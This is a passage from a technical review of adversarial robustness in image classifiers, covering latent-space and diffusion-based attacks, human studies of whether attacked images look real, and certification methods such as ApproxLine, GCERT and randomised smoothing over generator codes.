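Training against latent attacks gave no protection against pixel attacks, and training against pixel attacks gave only a little protection against latent ones. A network trained only on the generator's outputs gets no examples with pixel noise, so it does not learn to ignore that noise. Training against both kinds of attack kept nearly all of the pixel robustness. It also kept the latent robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but lost about a quarter of it on the ImageNet images.

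Latent training raised ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points on the ImageNet images, and by 6 points when the attack used during training took a single step. It lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 on CIFAR-100. The generator is the likely cause of this difference. According to the appendix of *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, the VAE could not model CIFAR-10 well, and small changes to its codes gave blurred images. The networks were therefore trained on blurred images and tested on sharp ones. Stutz and colleagues also found that the gain in accuracy shrank as the generators became less faithful to the data.

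### Unfamiliar attacks and the original photographs

Lin and colleagues also tested their networks on seven attacks not used in training: adversarially chosen fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped texture), JPEG compression and elastic warping, as well as L1 and L2 perturbations. The network trained against both kinds of attack did better than the pixel-trained network on all seven. Accuracy rose from 19.76% to 31.78% under the fog attack and from 41.98% to 51.36% under the L2 attack, but only from 50.43% to 51.61% under Gabor noise.

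The advantage is less consistent when the training method is TRADES. Adding latent attacks still helped against fog, JPEG compression and L2 perturbations, but it lowered accuracy by about a point under the snow and Gabor attacks and by 3.5 points under the pixel PGD attack.

All of these networks had been trained on projected images, so Lin and colleagues also tested them on the 7,200 original test photographs. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.72% to 67.21%, which shows that projection changes the images enough to affect a classifier. The accuracy of the network trained against both attacks fell only to 74.72%. Under the fog attack, this network was still much more accurate than the pixel-trained network, at 36.25% against 23.28%, but under pixel PGD it was slightly less accurate, at 34.63% against 37.32%.

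The results for the L1 attack are doubtful. For four of the five networks, the accuracies on photographs and on projected images are identical to two decimal places. With 7,200 test images this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table probably repeats the earlier column.

### Directions in which images vary most

The VAE comparison mixes the effect of the manifold with the effect of the VAE's quality. The eigenspace attack in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* avoids this problem because it adds the perturbation to the original photograph. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an L2 attack restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variance cut accuracy to 12%. Restricted to the 500 directions of least variance, the attack cut accuracy to 22%, and with no restriction it cut accuracy to 5.27%.

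This result is compatible with the measurements of Shamir and colleagues, whose attack needed a perturbation about six times as large when it had to stay on the manifold. They compared 128 on-manifold directions on CIFAR-10 with the 2,944 others, whereas the eigenspace experiment used 500 of each. Having many off-manifold directions helps an attacker a lot, but when the numbers were equal, perturbations along the directions in which images vary most did more damage.

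The results for an adversarially trained network are much less reliable. The paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks confined to 1,000 directions, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to the high-variance directions. Both figures are lower than the network's 73.22% under unrestricted L2 PGD. At the same budget, the unrestricted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much, because it can use the same 1,000 directions. Either the budgets differed or the unrestricted search was weak, so these figures cannot show that adversarial training neglects the manifold.

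The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect such neglect. In its model, the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the classifier relies less on a direction if it has learned a larger variance there. Training against pixel attacks multiplies the learned variance λ of a direction by

½ + 1/(cλ) + √(¼ + 1/(cλ))

Here c is the attacker's penalty per unit of squared perturbation length. With c = 10, a variance of 0.2 grows by 87%, while a variance of 10 grows by 2%. The classifier learns to rely less on the directions in which images hardly vary and uses the others almost as before.

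In latent space, a one-unit step in any direction moves the image by about one standard deviation. The variance λ therefore drops out of the formula, and with c = 10 the spread of the data grows by the same 19% in every direction on the manifold. As a result, training on latent attacks affects the classifier differently from training on pixel attacks. These formulas solve a simplified problem in which the budget limits the average perturbation rather than each one. The paper reports the same pattern in real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where attacked images had larger variance in the low-variance directions after pixel training and in the high-variance directions after latent training.

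### Latent robustness and ordinary accuracy

Buzhinsky and colleagues (2021) asked which classifiers best withstand latent attacks. They trained 15 small networks for each of three tasks: reading MNIST digits, sorting CelebA faces into women and men, and telling bedrooms from churches in the LSUN dataset. They split each set of 15 into five groups of three and trained each group differently. They gave one group only a single pass through the training data to make it less accurate, and trained others on images with visible random noise, which makes networks more robust to pixel attacks.

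The table gives the averages for faces. The pixel distance is the root-mean-square change per value in the smallest successful pixel perturbation. The latent distance is the length of the smallest successful latent perturbation divided by √d, so 0.1 is a tenth of the length of a typical code.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Accuracy under a latent attack of size 0.1 |
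|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Ordinary, with data augmentation | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| With noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| With noise and data augmentation | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |

The groups rank in the same order by latent distance as by accuracy. Training with noise increased the pixel distance about fourfold but slightly reduced the latent distance. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that accuracy measures how often a classifier fails on random natural images, while latent robustness measures how easily someone can find such a failure on purpose. Stutz and colleagues take a similar view, that on-manifold robustness is a matter of generalisation.

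The other datasets support this less clearly. On the bedrooms and churches, the noise-trained group had the lowest accuracy, 92.8%, but the largest latent distance, 0.103. On MNIST, the accuracies of all five groups were between 98.0% and 99.1%, too similar for a useful comparison. Buzhinsky and colleagues found no evidence that pixel robustness improves latent robustness, but did not rule out a link.

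Pixel robustness affected the images that the latent attack produced. For the noise-trained networks, the nearest errors were about as far away in latent space as for the other networks, but the images looked more different from the originals.

Buzhinsky and colleagues also tested five pretrained ImageNet classifiers on images from BigGAN. The one trained for robustness had a pixel distance of 0.0110, about 14 times that of the next best. Its latent distance was also the largest of the five, but only 5% above that of an ordinary ResNet-18 (0.077 against 0.074). Latent robustness correlated with accuracy, with coefficients from 0.47 to 0.68, but with only five classifiers, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

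### The same generator under different distances

Zaher and colleagues (2026) kept the generator fixed and varied the distance that guides the search. They wanted to make counterfactual explanations, so an adversarial example counts as a failure.

Zaher and colleagues used StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 generators on photographs of animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. The classifiers separated, for example, cats from dogs or healthy leaves from diseased ones. They compared their method, PCG, with four earlier search methods. REVISE takes ordinary gradient steps in latent space and penalises pixel distance. VSGD does the same without the penalty. RSGD corrects each step with the pullback of pixel distance, and RSGD-C with the pullback of the classifier's own features. PCG optimises a whole path from the original image to the new one under the robust feature metric described earlier.

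Zaher and colleagues scored the results with FID and with a robust version of FID that uses features from an adversarially trained network. They also defined a semantic margin. For each new image, they used the features of an adversarially trained network to find the 16 nearest training images of the target class and the 16 nearest from other classes. The margin is the average distance to the images from other classes minus the average distance to those of the target class, so a positive margin means that the new image lies closer to the target class. The table gives the results for animal faces.

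| Search | Reached the target label | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five searches nearly always changed the classifier's label. The negative margins for REVISE and VSGD show that many of their "dogs" were still closer to other animals than to dogs, and Zaher and colleagues judged most of the images from the four earlier searches to be adversarial. StyleGAN generated all of these images, but Zaher and colleagues call some of them off-manifold because they have distortions that no real photograph would have. Evidently, a search restricted to a generator's outputs can still produce an ordinary-looking adversarial example.

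The methods also differ in where the search starts. PCG begins with a real photograph of the target class, such as a dog, and pulls it towards the original cat. The earlier searches start at the cat and move towards images that the classifier labels "dog". A search that starts among real dogs has much less chance of ending on a cat that the classifier mislabels. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG from 15 different target photographs per original and found that the results differed from each other only about a fifth to a third as much as random members of the target class do. But every starting point was a real member of the target class, so the test can't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the metric.

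Another experiment shows more clearly how much the robust features contribute. Zaher and colleagues ran VSGD, which starts at the original image and uses no distance, on an adversarially trained classifier. Its robust FID was 16.6, compared with 39.7 on an ordinary classifier, where PCG scored 9.4. Robust features alone therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between VSGD and PCG, though here they belonged to the classifier under study.

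The scores also favour PCG to some extent, because they use adversarially trained features and PCG optimises features of this kind. Zaher and colleagues scored the images with a different network from the one in the metric, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Under standard FID, PCG's lead over RSGD-C is much smaller (8.3 against 12.7). A separate table gives what appears to be the same version of PCG a semantic margin of 0.42 instead of 0.74, which is still far above the other methods' margins.

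### What else can make a latent attack succeed

On the curve images of Kindermans and Staats, the strongest latent attack lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, while on On-Manifold ImageNet it reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.26%. Some of this difference must come from the classifiers, since the curve network misclassified 1.25% of unattacked images and the ImageNet network about 25%. The experimental designs also differ in ways unrelated to the classifier.

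Inversion error is the easiest of these to check, by measuring accuracy on reconstructions before any attack. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that their ordinary face classifiers were right on 98.4% of reconstructed faces and 97.6% of the photographs, so inversion error explains few of the errors that their attack found. For the noise-trained LSUN networks, accuracy fell from 92.8% on the original images to 89.9% on reconstructions. The tables in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* don't include accuracy on reconstructions before the attack, so an unknown part of the fall from 91.80% to 3.41% on CIFAR-10 may be due to the VAE's blur.

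Lin and colleagues removed inversion error by using the projected images as their dataset. The labels still come from the photographs, so a label may be wrong if the projection distorted the object.

Generator artefacts are harder to rule out, because a probable code can still produce a bad picture. When Buzhinsky and colleagues used their weaker shrinking of the code, about half of the smallest successful perturbations of faces produced visible artefacts, even though the altered codes were more probable than the originals. Stronger shrinking gave better pictures. Their church generator was also much worse than their bedroom generator, with an FID of 67.38 against 24.80, so an attack on church images may succeed by finding the generator's bad outputs. Generated images can also be too easy for classifiers. All five pretrained ImageNet classifiers were more accurate on BigGAN's images than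 on photographs, in one case by 23 points.

If the latent budget is too large, an attack can change an image's true label, but both Lin and colleagues and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* score attacked images against the original label. The VAEs take the class as an input, which should help preserve it. Lin and colleagues trained one StyleGAN on all ten categories, so their search could move an image from one category to another. On MNIST, the perturbations that Buzhinsky and colleagues found were so large that they moved the codes outside the region the generators were trained on. For faces, they note that the gender of a person who does not exist is not well defined, so a changed label isn't necessarily a mistake.

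Each study tests all its classifiers with the same generator and budget, so differences between classifiers are more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves. Such comparisons show that pixel robustness has a weak effect on latent robustness with StyleGAN, BigGAN, VAEs and the autoencoders that Buzhinsky and colleagues used for faces. They can still be misleading if one classifier reacts more strongly than another to the generator's artefacts.

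In some tasks, an attack cannot change the true label. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a latent attack on detectors that separate AI-generated images from photographs. The attack adjusts the noise from which Stable Diffusion generates a picture until the detector misclassifies it. The picture remains AI-generated whatever it shows, and because the attack starts from a generated picture, there is no inversion error. A missed picture counts as a detector failure even if it has visible artefacts, since the detector's task is to find signs of generation. However, the optimised noise may be very unlikely to be drawn at random, so a successful attack is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss pictures generated in the usual way.

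## Do people agree that the label is unchanged?

When an attack stays within a small pixel budget, researchers usually assume that it doesn't change the true label. Guided diffusion attacks have no such budget and often no original image, so someone has to look at the picture to tell whether it shows the intended class. People can also judge whether the picture looks real, but this is a separate question. A lizard recoloured bright red is still a lizard, although it looks edited. If the aim was a burger that a classifier would call a banana, a realistic picture of a banana is a failed attack.

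### Automatic substitutes

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many papers report automatic scores instead. LPIPS measures distance from an original, but it does not measure whether the change crossed a class boundary. FID ignores the intended labels, so a set of perfect photographs would score well even if every one showed the wrong class. The Inception Score also ignores the intended labels. It is high when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied.

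Another option is to run a different classifier on the picture. If it gives the intended label, that is some evidence that the picture still shows the class. Any other label is ambiguous, because the picture may no longer show the class, or the second classifier may be wrong for the same reason as the first. Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises sharks by the sea around them and so fails on a shark lying on sand. Classifiers trained on similar photographs often learn the same shortcut.

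Some attacks use the class given to the generator as the image's true label. Huang and Tang count an image as adversarial if the generator made it for class y and the classifier gives it the attacker's target label. Their definition does not depend on what a person sees in the image.

### Human labels in 2018

Song and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the unrestricted adversarial examples generated with their GAN. Five workers labeled each image, and the majority decided its label. An image counted as a success only if that label matched the class requested from the GAN and the classifier gave a different one.

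Their images showed digits, house numbers and faces, which anyone can label. ImageNet images are harder to label, because many of the thousand classes are breeds of dog or other categories that untrained people cannot tell apart. Later studies also used human raters, but many asked whether the image looked natural rather than what it showed.

### How SCOOTER tested attacked images

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that none of the earlier human studies supports statistically sound conclusions. They say these studies often omitted steps such as checking whether participants were paying attention and calculating how many participants were needed. They define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. Most people must give the changed image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different label, and people must rate it as about as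 real as an unmodified image. Their experiments tested only the last two conditions, and participants never said what an image showed.

Each participant rated 106 images on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real ImageNet photographs and 50 were attacked images, drawn at random, so a participant didn't necessarily see both versions of the same picture. The other six were attention checks, of which three were badly corrupted photographs and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

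The photographs came from a set of 2,966 that the attacked network classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed a single ImageNet object, and the researchers had removed pictures with watermarks, filters and similar alterations. The network was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations of 4/255.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and ran a separate study for each of six attacks. In total, 346 people completed the studies. Another 104 failed a colour-vision test, although everyone had declared normal colour vision, and 117 failed a test that required picking out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. A further 25 failed the attention checks. The median age was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented.

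Pay was based on £9 an hour, or £2.70 for an expected 18 minutes in most of the studies. In the two slowest studies, people took about 23 minutes on average, so they earned closer to £7 an hour. One study cost about £215, including partial pay for people who failed a check.

The first three studies had 61 to 74 participants each. To find out how many were needed, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each study and computed each group's average rating. The averages for real photographs had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the most extreme differed from the full study's average by 0.19. They therefore used 50 participants in later studies and treated a difference of up to 0.2 points as negligible.

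This calculation understates the uncertainty. Groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share most of their members, so their averages are bound to be similar. Correcting for the overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 50 new participants. The margin of 0.2 also reflects how much averages vary between groups, rather than how large a difference must be to matter to a viewer.

They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not show that two groups are the same. An equivalence test here assumes that the ratings differ by more than 0.2 and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. They also used a statistical model that allowed for different people having rated different images.

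### How people rated the attacks

Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours from a library of realistic ones. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack changes the latent array of a photograph while trying to preserve its layout, AdvPP samples images that stay close to the original in meaning, and ACA searches the model's latent space around the original.

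The table gives average ratings on the scale from −2 to +2. The Fréchet distance is computed like FID but with features from a newer network, and lower values are better.

| Attack | Success against the network | People: real photographs | People: attacked images | GPT-4o: attacked images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 548 |
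| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 793 |

People rated the attacked images well below the real ones in every study. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the equivalence margin of 0.2. The equivalence tests gave p-values of essentially 1, which is strong evidence that the gaps exceed the margin.

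Fazlija and colleagues report average ratings, not the percentage of images that people judged correctly. Across all six studies, the average was 0.87 for real photographs and −1.26 for attacked images, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.17. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen real photograph would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen attacked image about 89% of the time. This figure is rough because ratings on a five-point scale cannot follow a bell curve exactly.

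The ratings of real photographs also depended on the attack. People rated them lowest in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where they also took longest, so these attacks apparently made people less sure about all the images. The drop was larger than the 0.2 margin, even though all six studies drew their photographs from the same set.

These conditions favoured detection. The instructions described typical edits and showed examples, half of the pictures were attacked, and the entry test excluded people who were poor at spotting edits. To check the effect of the entry test, Fazlija and colleagues added seven people to the cAdv study who had got only four pairs right, and the average rating of attacked images rose by just 0.02. The robust network probably mattered more, because it resists small pixel changes and an attack has to alter the picture more to fool it than to fool an ordinary network. The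 NCF and cAdv images were more garish than the examples in the papers that introduced those attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how real its images look, but their results suggest an inverse relationship. The two attacks with the lowest success rates had the best ratings, and the one with the highest had the worst. Six attacks is a small sample, but a seventh study fits the pattern. It tested an attack designed to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. The attack succeeded on only 108 photographs (3.6%), and its images had an average rating of −0.52, level with AdvPP's.

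### Where automatic scores disagree with people

The ranking by Fréchet distance is nearly the reverse of the human ranking. AdvPP has the highest distance and NCF the lowest, although people found NCF's images the least convincing. NCF also comes first in the combined ranking from eight automatic measures.

Part of this disagreement comes from the number of images. NCF succeeded on about 2,735 photographs and AdvPP on 241, and a Fréchet distance computed from few images comes out too high. NCF's images also included recoloured copies of nearly every photograph in the reference set, so as a group they resembled that set more closely than AdvPP's altered copies of 8% of it. The score therefore improved when an attack succeeded more often, even if its images looked no more real.

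Measures that compare each attacked image with its original avoid this problem but did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS, against the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks.

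Some of these low values may reflect noise in the human ratings, because the NCF study collected fewer than two ratings per image on average. Noise doesn't explain the AdvPP result, where each image had about ten ratings and the correlation was still only 0.10.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can read images, did better on most attacks. Given similar instructions, it rated 96% of real photographs as real. It rated as modified about 90% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, 61% of those from ACA and only 29% of those from AdvPP. People also found ACA and AdvPP the hardest to judge. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would have cost about $5, so Fazlija and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o for a first screening.

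The number of other classifiers an image fooled was almost unrelated to its human rating, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08.

### Published success rates

Papers on new attacks report much higher success rates, usually against ordinary networks. The table covers attacks on ResNet-50. The figures for VENOM, a text-guided diffusion attack by Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), come from Huang and Tang's comparison. SSIM compares an image's local patterns of brightness and contrast with those of a reference image, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

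| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success against other classifiers | Image-quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% (nine classifiers) | FID 44.9, LPIPS 0.124, SSIM 0.83 |
| NatADiff, random target class | 96.9% | 51.8% (eight classifiers) | FID 66.5, Inception Score 26.0 |
| NatADiff, similar target class | 99.3% | 64.3% (eight classifiers) | FID 51.4, Inception Score 43.2 |
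| VENOM | 97.5% | 33.0% (three classifiers) | SSIM 0.72 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the papers used different classifiers and reference images. For NatADiff, Huang and Tang report a success rate of 18.7% against the Inception-v3 network, while Collins and colleagues report 60.1% for random targets. Huang and Tang do not explain the difference.

The quality scores are also hard to interpret. Collins and colleagues computed an FID of 58.0 for the unaltered photographs they used as a baseline. By that measure, NatADiff's images with similar target classes resemble ImageNet more closely than the real photographs do.

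Huang and Tang did not have people check the labels for their own attack or for the ones they compared it with, including VENOM. Collins and colleagues showed 22 participants 60 images each, made to attack ResNet-50, and asked whether each image contained the true class, the attacker's class or neither. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attacker's class in 7% and neither in 2%. The 9% of cases in which they did not see the true class is close to the 10% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for pixel attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

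The true figure for the whole attack could be higher, because Collins and colleagues used only 148 easily recognised classes and named the true class in the question, which may have prompted people to see it. But people also mislabel ordinary photographs, and the study gives no error rate for unattacked images.

The same paper shows how a success rate can rise because labels change. With ResNet-50 as the target, Collins and colleagues raised the strength of the prompt that names both classes from 0 to 0.5. The average success rate over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and the FID and Inception Score both improved. But at high strengths some pictures contained both objects, and others showed only the one that didn't match the label. A classifier that names the unlabelled object in such a picture is correct, but its answer still counts towards the success rate. Collins and colleagues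 chose a strength of 0.2 after inspecting images by hand.

Image artefacts cause a similar problem. When NatADiff targeted ViT-H, a large transformer, with a randomly chosen wrong class, its images had visible artefacts and an FID of 88.0. They fooled the nine classifiers 73.2% of the time on average, the highest rate for any version of the attack, but Collins and colleagues say the artefacts inflated this rate. The human study did not include these images.

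A human check puts an upper limit on how much changed labels contribute to an attack's success rate. If a classifier fails to give the intended label to a share S of the images, and people do not see the intended class in a share q, then at least S − q of the images are real classifier errors. For NatADiff against ResNet-50, S is 97% to 99% and q is about 9%, so at least 88% are real errors. The uncertainty matters more when images made for one network are tested on another. NatADiff's images with random targets fooled ViT-H 36.8% of the time, and if all the changed labels were among those successes, only about 28% of the images would be real errors. ScoreAdv has no measured q, so its average success rate of 51.2% against other classifiers could include any mixture of fooled classifiers and changed pictures.

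## Certificates over a generator's latent space

With a generator, a certificate can cover a set of latent codes instead of a set of pixel changes. The verifier, the program that produces the proof, joins the generator g and the classifier f into one network, f(g(z)), that maps a code z to a label. It works out which labels this network can give for codes in the set.

Most verifiers for pixel perturbations enclose each layer's possible outputs in a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. This works badly with a generator. On the circle, the codes from 0 to 0.5 produce the upper half, from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Any convex shape around that half also contains (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from every image the generator can make. For photographs, the equivalent is the pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures, as Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) point out in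 *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. A verifier that must also prove the label for such meaningless images will usually fail, even if the classifier is right on every image the generator makes.

### Following a line segment through the network

Mirman and colleagues avoid convex shapes where they can. Their verifier, ApproxLine, covers every code on the straight line between two endpoints, such as the codes of two photographs.

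A linear layer turns a line segment into another line segment, so the verifier only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a coordinate crosses zero, so the verifier cuts the segment at those points, and the layer is linear on each piece. Repeating this through all the layers gives the exact set of outputs as a chain of segments. ExactLine, an earlier method, works this way, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and better generators produce more pieces.

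When a chain has more than 1,000 points, ApproxLine replaces some of its shorter segments with boxes. A box records only the smallest and largest values of each neuron, and the verifier merges neighbouring boxes into one. The boxes contain every output in the segments they replace, so a proof about them is still valid. They also contain outputs the network never produces, so the verifier may fail to prove something true.

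Each piece has a weight equal to the share of the original codes it represents. In a small example, Mirman and colleagues start with four segments joining the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU layer cuts the first and third segments in half, which makes six. The verifier replaces the first five with a single box with opposite corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) and a weight of 0.6. After the last layer, the whole box has the correct label, but part of the remaining segment does not. The probability of a correct label is therefore at least 0.6. The verifier can tighten this bound by measuring how much of the remaining segment has the correct label. Only a box that lies partly in the correct region leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds.

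Mirman and colleagues tested the method on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces, using autoencoders and a network that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". The decoder and the detector together have nearly 100,000 neurons. For 100 pairs of images with matching attributes, they bounded the average probability that a face generated from a point between the two images' latent codes keeps those attributes. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average and took under 30 seconds per pair to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often exceeded the 60-second limit. A fast convex method proved nothing. Two convex methods that are more precise also proved nothing on MNIST, where the networks were small enough to test them.

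They also certified specific changes to a face. Interpolating between the code of a photograph and the code of its mirror image makes the head appear to turn, which should not affect any of the 40 attributes. Even for the worst of four autoencoders, the detector provably kept 32 attributes constant throughout the turn. When they added a moustache by moving the code in a fixed direction, 30 attributes provably stayed constant. "No beard" stayed constant on only part of the path, a share the verifier bounded between 0.83522 and 0.83528. These changes may not be errors, because a detector could reasonably treat a moustache as facial hair that rules out "no beard".

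Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) published a later version as *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* and renamed the verifier GenProve. Both versions certify only the codes on the line. An attacker who is allowed to move a 64-number code in any direction can leave the line immediately, so a certificate for a turning head does not cover a head that turns and smiles slightly.

### Directions that change one property

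Moving along the line between two photographs' codes can also change several properties of the image at once. If the detector's output changes as the head turns, the detector may be wrong, or the generator may have altered the face. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a check of whether the two networks are consistent, which tests one network only if the other is trustworthy.

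*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem with GCERT, a framework that represents each kind of change, such as a different weather filter or a change to the eyes, as a direction in latent space. GCERT requires independence, meaning that moving along a direction changes only the intended property, and continuity, meaning that the image changes smoothly as the code moves. It encourages continuity by adding a smoothness term to the generator's training loss. If both properties hold, the line from one code to another contains all the intermediate versions of the change and nothing else.

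The verifier then only has to handle a much simpler set. With a moderate amount of computation, GCERT makes complete certification possible, meaning that the verifier can prove the property whenever it is true. But the proof does not establish that the direction changes only one property, so someone still has to check that by looking at the images.

In conference slides on GCERT, Yuan (2023) reports that geometric changes were not a major problem for the classifiers. Changes of artistic style and weather filters were more likely to change the predicted label, which fits earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Local changes to a face or object also often changed the predicted label, but Yuan notes that they may alter key attributes, in which case the new label could be correct.

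### Adding noise to the code

Randomised smoothing can certify a whole ball of codes and doesn't need to analyse the layers. It defines a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the code many times, generates an image each time and returns the most common label:

smoothed label of z = most likely value of f(g(z + δ)), where δ has standard deviation σ in every coordinate

Let p be the probability of the most likely label. Moving the code by a distance r also moves the noise, so p may fall. In the worst case, the codes with that label fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move, the same shape that gives the minimum in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half, and the label stays the same, as long as r is below

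R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

If the runner-up label has a known probability q, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

With σ = 0.30 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.30 × 2.33 ≈ 0.70. That is 7% of the typical length of a 100-number code, which is 10, and 3% of the typical length of StyleGAN's 512-number codes, which is about 22.6 if they are Gaussian. The noise itself has a typical length of 3 in the first case and 6.8 in the second. It is much longer than the certified radius because it spreads over all directions, whereas the certificate must hold for a move in the most harmful one. For the ten-number codes that Stutz and colleagues used, 0.70 is over a fifth of the typical length, but the certificate would still not cover their full attack budget, which allows moves of up to 0.95.

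In practice one has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to f, and the smoothed classifier takes a code as input. To apply the smoothed classifier to a photograph, one first has to find a code for the photograph by inverting the generator, which introduces errors.

Smoothing doesn't have to cover every direction. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, allow changes only along five directions of StyleGAN's latent space, which control pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each direction i has its own limit εᵢ, and a change with components δᵢ must satisfy

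(δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

Changing the pose by half its limit therefore still allows the age to change by 87% of its limit. Measuring each change against its own limit avoids having to compare a unit of "smile" with a unit of "pose", but the limits themselves are then hard to choose. Pérez and colleagues assume that small enough changes along these directions preserve the person's identity, which is easy to accept for a smile but harder for age or gender.

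Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the permitted changes from pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. Their generator takes the original image and a code, and every code within a fixed distance of the centre produces a permitted variant. Smoothing over this code gives certificates against changes in lighting that are hard to write as a formula.

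### A test on concept-bottleneck classifiers

*Interpretable but Fragile* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used latent smoothing to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them. Both classifiers labelled the same generated images. A StyleGAN made pictures of 200 bird species, and a BigGAN made pictures from RIVAL-10, a dataset with the same kinds of classes as CIFAR-10.

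The table shows the results for birds. Accuracy is the share of images for which the smoothed classifier gave the reference label with sufficient confidence, and the radius is an average over those images.

| Noise σ | Ordinary: accuracy | Bottleneck: accuracy | Ordinary: radius | Bottleneck: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
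| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

The ordinary classifier did slightly better at every noise level except the lowest, where its accuracy was lower. Tripling the noise from 0.10 to 0.30 raised its radius by only about a fifth and lowered its accuracy by 19 points. No classifier could do much better if the species were equally common and the codes Gaussian, because by the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, half of all codes would then lie within 0.23 of a different label.

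Zhang, Hu and colleagues got a different ranking when they attacked the latent code directly. The bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary one. Both rankings can be right, because certificates give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound.

On RIVAL-10, both classifiers had 100% accuracy at every noise level and almost identical radii, up to 0.74 at σ = 0.30. These radii mostly reflect the number of samples. With 1,000 noisy images per code, the maximum radius is about 2.5σ, reached when every image gets the same label, and the reported averages are all close to it. With 100,000 samples, the maximum at σ = 0.30 would rise from about 0.75 to about 1.15. If ten equally common classes shared one Gaussian latent space, at least 78% of codes would lie within 0.74 of another label, so labels this stable would be impossible. BigGAN takes the class as a separate input,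 which probably explains why noise on the code rarely changed the class.

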